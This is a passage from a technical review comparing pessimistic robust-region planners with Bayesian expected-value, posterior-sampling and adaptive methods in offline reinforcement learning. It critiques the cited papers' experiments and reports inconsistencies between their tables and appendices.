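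The population model has 20 population levels and two actions, treating a pest or leaving it alone. The planner had an informative prior based on the growth model, with normal distributions instead of the Dirichlet. With this prior, the credible region gained more than it had in RiverSwim, RSVF gained even more, and there were still no violations. The figure's caption gives the confidence level as 90%, but the text gives it as 95% for all experiments. The improvement came from knowing how populations grow, so it is weak evidence about posteriors built from counts alone.

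### Regions shaped to fit the values

Behzadian and colleagues tested whether their weighted L1 regions raise the guarantee, using five problems and 20 samples for each state-action pair. The problems were RiverSwim, population control, inventory management, a deteriorating machine with ten states and two repair actions, and Cart-Pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. They divided Cart-Pole's continuous states into 200 cells.

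The loss is the difference between the optimal value in the mean model and the computed guarantee, divided by the magnitude of that optimal value. For RiverSwim, a loss of 0.25 means the guarantee is 25% lower than the mean model's optimal value. In the machine and population problems, all values are costs, so a loss of 0.41 means the guaranteed cost is 41% higher than the mean model's optimal cost.

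| Problem | Credible region, equal weights | Credible region, fitted weights | Hoeffding region, equal weights | Hoeffding region, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-Pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Fitted weights reduced the loss in every problem, by an average factor of 2.8 for credible regions and 1.6 for Hoeffding regions. The Cart-Pole figures do not match the appendix, which lists guarantees of 3.82 and 8.25 for the two credible regions and 11.11 for the mean model, implying losses of 0.66 and 0.26. With the appendix's figures for all five problems, the loss for credible regions falls by a factor of 2.3 on average instead of 2.8.

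In the population problem, weighting could hardly improve the Hoeffding region. With about 50 states and 20 visits, the standard L1 bound allows a distance of about 2.1. Two probability vectors can never be more than 2 apart, so the region contains every possible transition vector. Even the best Bayesian guarantee can be weak. In the inventory problem, the mean model's value is 163.1, while the L1 credible region guarantees only 3.64 with equal weights and 15.0 with fitted weights.

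One method for choosing the weights uses a conic program to minimise a tighter bound on the region's width. It takes more computation than the simple weighting formula, but at the 5% level its guarantees from credible regions were lower in all five problems.

A more serious problem is that, according to the appendix, each credible region was based on only 20 posterior draws. With so few draws, the sizing rule always picks the largest distance, so the region covers about 95% of the posterior for one state-action pair on average. RiverSwim requires 99.6% per pair, and larger problems require more. In the inventory problem, a policy uses 31 pairs, and the chance that all 31 true transition vectors lie inside their regions would be only about 22%.

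An L1 region with equal weights can tolerate this shortfall because it is much larger than a single value vector requires. Fitting the weights removes that slack. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from guarantees that fail more often than stated, but the paper reports no violation rates to check this against.

The reported results also don't fit this description well. With 20 draws, the rule selects the largest distance at both $\delta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, so the two guarantees should differ only by sampling noise. But the Bayesian guarantee is higher at $\delta=0.5$ in every problem, and a third higher for the equally weighted regions in RiverSwim. The appendix may not describe the computation completely.

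The theory for the frequentist regions requires separate data for choosing the weights and the size, but Behzadian and colleagues used the same data for both. They write that this "does compromise the percentile guarantees", although the sentence begins with "However" and may be missing a "not". They give no figures on this.

### Policies scored on draws from the posterior

Lobo and colleagues compared policies rather than guarantees. They computed a Dirichlet posterior from a dataset and drew separate sets of transition models from it for planning and testing. Each policy's score is a low quantile of its return across the test models. The table gives the 5% quantile for four problems. The two population problems each have 50 states and five actions but differ in the number of posterior draws.

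| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, few draws | Population, many draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile update | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Normal approximation of the quantile | 67.3 | 453 | −4,006 | −4,570 |
| L1 credible region, fitted weights | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| L1 credible region, equal weights | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Hoeffding region | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

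The quantile update clearly beat the equally weighted credible region in three of the four columns. In RiverSwim the difference is negligible, given the quantile update's interval of ±5.1. Three of the credible-region and normal-approximation methods and the equally weighted L1 region all scored 67.27 there, with an interval of zero. They probably all found policies with the same return, which would mean that the extra pessimism of the larger regions did not reduce policy quality. In the inventory problem, fitted weights closed nearly all of the gap to the quantile update. The Hoeffding planner's score of zero there suggests that it never ordered any stock.

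Lobo and colleagues describe another baseline, soft-robust, as maximising the average return over the posterior models without any pessimism. They also scored the policies at the 15% and 30% levels.

| Problem | Level | Quantile update | Soft-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 5% | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| RiverSwim | 15% | 83.5 | 115.3 |
| RiverSwim | 30% | 100.3 | 165.2 |
| Inventory | 5% | 458.0 | 460.6 |
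| Inventory | 15% | 475.0 | 477.8 |
| Inventory | 30% | 483.1 | 484.5 |
| Population, few draws | 5% | −3,102 | −3,647 |
| Population, few draws | 15% | −1,878 | −2,053 |
| Population, few draws | 30% | −1,118 | −692 |
| Population, many draws | 5% | −4,577 | −6,933 |
| Population, many draws | 15% | −3,338 | −3,869 |
| Population, many draws | 30% | −1,850 | −1,565 |

At the 5% level, the quantile update scored higher in three of the four comparisons. At 30%, soft-robust scored higher in all four, even though the score was the quantile that the quantile update is designed to raise. Soft-robust also scored clearly higher in RiverSwim at 15%, which the paper's discussion doesn't mention. Lobo and colleagues suggest that maximising the mean works well when the required level of robustness is low, but note that soft-robust provides no probabilistic guarantee. The results also fit the earlier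 finding that a chain of low quantiles can be too pessimistic about the whole return.

For each problem, Lobo and colleagues trained nine or ten agents per method, each on a random 80% of the same collection of posterior models. The reported intervals therefore reflect the choice of posterior draws, but not how the results would change with a different dataset.

The two population columns show how much the sampled models can affect the results. The soft-robust policy scored −3,647 with 80 training models and 100 test models, and −6,933 with 800 and 1,000. If both columns come from the same posterior, 100 test models are too few to estimate the 5% quantile reliably, because the estimate depends on about five of them. Eighty training models are also too few to estimate the 0.1% quantile that the theoretical guarantee requires with 50 states.

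### What a test on the planner's own posterior can miss

Drawing the test models from the posterior is a valid way to find which policy has the best low quantile assuming the posterior is right, but it doesn't test that assumption. The Hoeffding region is designed to hold for every possible true MDP, including those that are unlikely under the prior, and this score doesn't measure the benefit of that protection.

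A bad prior can even look good in such a test. In the earlier example, a harmful state has not occurred in 100 visits. With the Perks prior over 100 states, the probability of moving to that state would be below 0.003% in 95% of the test models, so the planner would score well by ignoring it. Tests with a fixed true MDP in which the transition has a probability of 1% would expose the error.

The frequentist baselines in all three studies are also weak, because they use Hoeffding bounds on the whole transition vector. A comparison with exact confidence limits, such as Clopper–Pearson or Gaffke's, would show how much of the Bayesian advantage comes from the prior and how much from avoiding loose bounds.

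Behzadian and colleagues did try a Bernstein bound and report that it made little difference. Their version could not have helped, however, because it sets the variance to its largest possible value. In their Hoeffding bound, the probability of an error above $\psi$ is a sum of terms that contain

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\psi^2n}{2w^2}\Big),\qquad\text{and in their Bernstein bound}\qquad\exp\Big(-\frac{3\psi^2n}{6w^2+4\psi w}\Big),$$

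where $w$ is a weight. Without the term $4\psi w$, the two expressions would be equal. With it, the Bernstein bound is always the looser one. The result says nothing about penalties that use the observed variance, such as VI-LCB's.

None of the three studies compares a Dirichlet radius with such a penalty on the same data. None varies the prior on a fixed problem and dataset, or reports how the results change when some actions have far fewer records than others. Petrik and Russell sampled every state equally to keep the sampling policy from influencing the results, and Behzadian and colleagues gave each pair 20 samples. Equal counts remove much of the reason for pessimism. The SPIBB experiments used data from a behavior policy, but they compared count thresholds instead of radii.

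A more informative experiment would fix several true MDPs, some with rare harmful transitions, and generate many datasets from each using a policy that seldom tries certain actions. Every planner would use the same datasets, and the Bayesian planners would run with several priors. The experiment would report the true value of the chosen policy separately from the violation rate of its guarantee. With 1,000 datasets per MDP, a violation rate of 5% would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

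## Whether a planner with a posterior needs pessimism

The experiments compared different ways of being pessimistic, but a Bayesian can object to all of them. In standard decision theory, someone with a probability distribution over the unknowns chooses the option with the highest expected value, without a separate penalty for uncertainty. Applied to offline planning, the argument has three premises:

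1. The posterior correctly expresses all the uncertainty about the transition probabilities.
2. The aim is the highest expected return.
3. The planner can compute the policy that achieves this aim.

If all three hold, the best policy is the one with the highest posterior expected value. A planner that subtracts a radius maximises a different objective, because the subtraction adds an aversion to uncertainty that is not part of the stated aim.

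In the opening example with a flat prior, action B (3 successes in 4 trials) has a posterior mean of 0.667 and action A (60 in 100) has 0.598. With every pessimistic update, the planner chose A, which yields 0.069 fewer successes per decision on average than B if the prior is right.

The posterior mean already allows for the likelihood that B's record was lucky, which is why it is 0.667 and not 0.75. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, actions that succeed three times in four have an average true rate of 2/3. This holds even when the planner picks B because of its record, since the posterior already takes all the records into account. With the right prior, overestimation from lucky records, the original reason for pessimism, therefore doesn't justify a penalty.

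### The best fixed policy

Maximising posterior expected value takes more than solving the mean model, because that does not generally give the mean value. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, search for the best fixed policy, one that depends only on the current state and does not change after deployment.

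For a sampled model with transition matrix $T_\pi$ under policy $\pi$, and with rewards $r$ that depend only on the state, the value has a closed form:

$$v=(I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1}r$$

The method starts from a slightly randomised version of the best policy for the mean model. At each step it draws fresh models from the posterior, averages the policy's value across them and adjusts the action probabilities in the direction that raises the average. This search can stop at a local optimum.

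A similar linear system gives the variance of the return $G$ within each model $M$. Averaging over the posterior then separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\text{Var}(G)=\underbrace{\text{Var}_M\big(\mathbb E[G\mid M]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_M\big[\text{Var}(G\mid M)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

In the Start–End example with a uniform prior and $\gamma=1/2$, the epistemic part is 0.078 and the aleatoric part is 0.093. The planner can report both, but neither affects its choice of policy.

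The best fixed policy may have to be random. Valdettaro and Faisal show this with a casino where each round costs 1 and the player can leave or play. A win pays 10 in the next step and ends the game, while a loss leads to another round. The player either always wins or always loses, with equal probability, and $\gamma=0.99$. A fixed policy that always plays would lose forever if the player can't win. The best fixed policy plays each round with probability 0.69, so it eventually leaves.

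The method's main test used small synthetic MDPs with five states and five actions, 250 for each dataset size. With few records, its policies earned more reward in the true MDP than those from the plug-in model, the mean model or Delage and Mannor's second-order approximation. With plenty of data, the mean model was sometimes slightly better. The true transition vectors came from a flat Dirichlet distribution, so the test gives little evidence of how the method performs when the prior is wrong. The test also did not include a pessimistic planner.

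### A policy that keeps learning

A player who remembers the first round can do better in the casino. After one loss, this player knows that every later round will also be a loss, so they leave. The table compares this adaptive policy with the best fixed policy and with a planner that uses the 5% quantile update and never plays.

| Policy | Value if play always wins | Value if play always loses | Average |
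|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: leave at once | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Best fixed policy | 5.84 | −3.16 | 1.34 |
| Adaptive: play once, leave after a loss | 8.90 | −1.99 | 3.46 |

(The paper gives the value of leaving at once as 1, but its own formula gives −1.)

A Bayes-adaptive policy does this in general. It treats the table of posterior parameters $c$ as part of the state and updates the table after every transition:

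$$V(s,c)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar p_c(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s',\,c+e_{s,a,s'})\Big]$$

Here $\bar p_c$ is the posterior mean under $c$, and $e_{s,a,s'}$ adds one to the count for the transition just made. The equation is exact even though it uses only posterior means, because the counts change along each imagined path. It also includes the value of information, since an action can lead to counts that allow better decisions later.

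Suppose action A is known to succeed 60% of the time, and the alternative is an untried action D with a flat prior. After deployment, the planner will make 100 decisions and observe the outcome of each. A pessimistic planner values D at 0.05, so it always chooses A and never gets the data that could change its estimate of D. A fixed policy that maximises posterior expected value also chooses A, because D's mean is 0.5.

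A simple adaptive rule tries D ten times, then keeps whichever action has the higher posterior mean. The table shows the expected number of successes.

| True success rate of D | Always A | Ten trials of D, then the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 56.0 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 57.5 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 89.7 |
| Average over the flat prior | 60 | 65.3 |

The trials sacrifice little reward if D is bad and increase reward over the remaining 90 decisions if it is good. They would not be worthwhile with only a few decisions left. In the discounted problem with $\gamma=0.9$, the best adaptive policy tries D if A's success rate is below about 0.70.

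Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is feasible only for very small problems. With two uncertain actions and two outcomes each, there are 176,851 possible tables of new counts after 100 decisions, and the number grows rapidly with the number of states. Practical planners must approximate the solution, and the expected-value argument does not guarantee that an approximation will beat a well-computed pessimistic policy.

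### Posterior sampling without a penalty

A planner can use much less computation by drawing a single model from the posterior and following that model's best policy. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) shows that this can work without an explicit penalty.

Let $P^*$ be the true model, $P$ the sampled one, and $\pi(P)$ the best policy for $P$. Given the data, $P^*$ and $P$ have the same distribution. For any function $L$ of the policy and the data, $L(\pi(P^*))$ and $L(\pi(P))$ therefore have the same mean. If $L$ is a lower bound on the true value $V$ of every policy, then

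$$\mathbb E\big[V(\pi(P^*))-V(\pi(P))\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[V(\pi(P^*))-L(\pi(P))\big]=\mathbb E\big[V(\pi(P^*))-L(\pi(P^*))\big].$$

The right-hand side depends only on how tight the bound is for the truly optimal policy, as in the coverage bounds for pessimistic planners. But the planner never computes $L$, which appears only in the proof. If the bound fails with probability $\delta$, the loss grows by at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

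"Expected" here means an average over true MDPs drawn from the prior, the datasets they produce and the planner's random draws. The bound doesn't limit the loss in a particular MDP, and Uehara and Sun state that they give up the worst-case guarantee. The policy with the highest posterior expected value does at least as well as the planner on this average, so the bound applies to it too. In the choice between A and B, sampling one model picks B about 66% of the time and succeeds at an average rate of 0.643, compared with 0.667 for always picking B.

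Their full algorithm, PS-PO, draws a new model in each of $T$ rounds and takes a small step towards a better policy for that model. The sampled models agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so the policy cannot keep exploiting the same error. For a tabular MDP with $N$ records, the expected loss is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{Bayes}}\,S^2A\,\ln(NSA)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{T}}\right).$$

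$C_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the single-policy concentrability coefficient averaged over the prior.

This average makes "partial coverage" a demanding condition for Dirichlet priors. With positive pseudo-counts everywhere, almost any action is optimal in some of the possible MDPs. If the data collector never tries one of these actions, the coefficient is infinite in those MDPs, and so is the average. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for the untried action D. The theorem also applies to the best of the $T$ policies, but the algorithm returns the last one. An offline planner can't tell which policy was best.

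### The recent dispute over conservatism

Researchers working on larger problems have had the same disagreement since 2025. Most methods for these problems are explicitly conservative, such as by penalizing uncertain actions. Much of this research replaces the Dirichlet posterior with an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same data, and uses how much their predictions differ as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

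*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of dropping the penalty. They trained policies with memory on 100 neural-network models. In a two-action test where the data covered only one action, the unpenalised agent tried the other action after deployment and kept using it if it was better, while a heavily penalised agent never tried it.

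Ni and colleagues had mixed results on 33 simulated control datasets. Their method set a new best score on seven, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On the largest group, 12 simulated walking and running tasks, it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

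They also added penalties of different strengths to their own method. On the same 12 tasks, a modest penalty changed the average score from 80.1 to 80.4, and the strongest lowered it to 57.4. But on one task, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best setting varied between tasks. Settings for their method and the methods they compared it against were tuned in the true environment, which a real offline planner can't do.

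The method is still somewhat cautious, because it stops an imagined trajectory when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes its method, PSPO, as free of pessimism, but PSPO includes a term that pulls the policy towards the one that collected the data. Lin and colleagues say that this term is only for stability, and report that performance drops significantly without it, but it also discourages actions that the data-collecting policy rarely took.

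*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a method with adjustable pessimism. It draws $N$ models, keeps the $k$ with the lowest expected next-state values and gives the lowest of these the most weight. With $k=1$, the planner uses the worst sampled model. Raising $k$ makes it less pessimistic, and with $k=N$ and equal weights it uses the plain average.

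| Work | Treatment of uncertainty | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Valdettaro and Faisal | Posterior mean, no penalty | Tabular, Dirichlet posterior |
| Uehara and Sun | Posterior sampling, no penalty | General theory with a tabular case |
| Ni and colleagues | Adaptive policy, no penalty | Neural-network ensemble |
| Lin and colleagues (PSPO) | Posterior sampling, pull towards the old policy | Neural-network ensemble |
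| Lin and colleagues (adjustable) | More weight on low-value models | Neural-network ensemble |

The neural-network results are weak evidence for or against pessimism in tabular planning. Much of the difficulty in the neural-network setting comes from networks that assign high values to actions outside the data. A tabular planner with an exact posterior does not make this error, so it has less need for a penalty, but it also has less to gain from the techniques Ni and colleagues used to remove the penalty.

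### When the prior is wrong

The expected-value argument depends on having a good prior. A uniform prior over many next states implies, with little uncertainty, that an untried action will lead to roughly average value, and a planner that maximises posterior expected value uses that average without adjusting for the lack of data.

Valdettaro and Faisal ran into this problem with intensive-care records that group patients into 752 states and treatments into 25 actions. They first gave every next state the pseudo-count that best explained the data, 0.072, which adds up to a prior mass of 54 over all the states. After five visits, the minimum they allowed, the prior makes up about 92% of the posterior mean. A treatment that failed all five times could therefore look better than a well-tested one that occasionally worked, and they found a state where this seemed to have happened.

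They then limited the possible next states to death and the states already observed after that treatment, with one pseudo-count each. If all five visits led to the same non-fatal state, the estimated chance of death at the next step is 1/7. This is close to adding an imagined visit to the worst state, except that the pessimism is now in the prior instead of the update. With this prior, their policy's posterior expected value was about 2.1% higher on average than the plug-in policy's, but that figure was calculated from the same model, not from patient outcomes.

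A planner that can assign a probability to its prior being wrong can account for that doubt without a penalty. Suppose success rates might instead follow a Beta(1, 3) distribution, under which most actions fail. B's posterior mean would then be 0.5 and A's 0.587, so choosing B would lose 0.087 instead of gaining 0.069. B remains the better choice unless the posterior probability of this alternative prior exceeds about 44%.

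The stronger argument for pessimism is that some doubts can't be expressed as probabilities. Planning with a low posterior quantile leaves some room for errors from these doubts, but it doesn't protect against a prior that is confident and wrong. Reliable protection requires a set of priors or a confidence bound that is valid whatever the prior, such as Gaffke's.

### One deployment or many

Maximising the average makes most sense for someone who faces many similar decisions and can offset losses with gains. Having many customers doesn't offset the losses, because all the customers share the same unknown success rate. Losses average out only across separate systems with independent errors.

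Bayesians can answer that if a low return is especially harmful, the planner should include that harm in its objective. Suppose the firm fails if the success rate is below 0.4. Under the flat prior, the chance of this is 8.7% for B and almost zero for A. A is then the better choice if failure is as bad for the firm as a drop of more than about 0.79 in the success rate. The harm of failure justifies the caution, and the planner doesn't have to choose an arbitrary quantile level.

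The need for a guarantee is also not a reason to maximise it. The planner can treat the guarantee as a constraint and maximise posterior expected value among the policies that meet it. Policy B has the highest expected value, and the 5% quantile of its return is 0.34. If that is acceptable, the planner gains nothing by switching to A. But if a regulator requires a 95% chance of a return of at least 0.5, only A qualifies, with a quantile of 0.52.

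### Policies that cannot adapt

An adaptive policy must be able to observe outcomes after deployment and be allowed to change its actions in response. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues against strong conservatism only for such settings, and accepts that moderate conservatism may still be necessary. It adds that extending offline learning theory to policies that discover good actions after deployment is still largely an open problem.

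In *Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)*, Chatterjee (2026) argues that a planner that cannot explore has to use uncertainty as a safety mechanism. The proposed planner subtracts a multiple of the posterior standard deviation from each action's value and penalises departures from the old policy. The theory covers finite MDPs, but the experiment uses CartPole, a continuous balancing task, with an approximate posterior.

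If the planner can't learn after deployment, new information has no value, so the planner has no reason to favor uncertain actions. But that alone doesn't give it a reason to avoid them. Chatterjee's argument is therefore incomplete, because its conclusion also requires a doubtful prior, errors in the computed values, or an objective that gives extra weight to losses.

Even so, mistakes do more harm when a policy cannot adapt. If B really succeeds only 34% of the time, an adaptive planner will soon return to A, while a fixed policy will go on using B. Mistakes also do more harm when their effects are irreversible, even if the policy is adaptive. In the earlier example of a risky action and a state worth −100 that has not yet occurred, the uniform prior gives the action a posterior expected value of about 0.5, compared with 0 for the safe alternative, so a planner that maximises expected value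 chooses the risky action. The posterior still gives a 14% chance that this action is worse than the safe one, and the planner might have no evidence of this until the harm occurs. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical settings.
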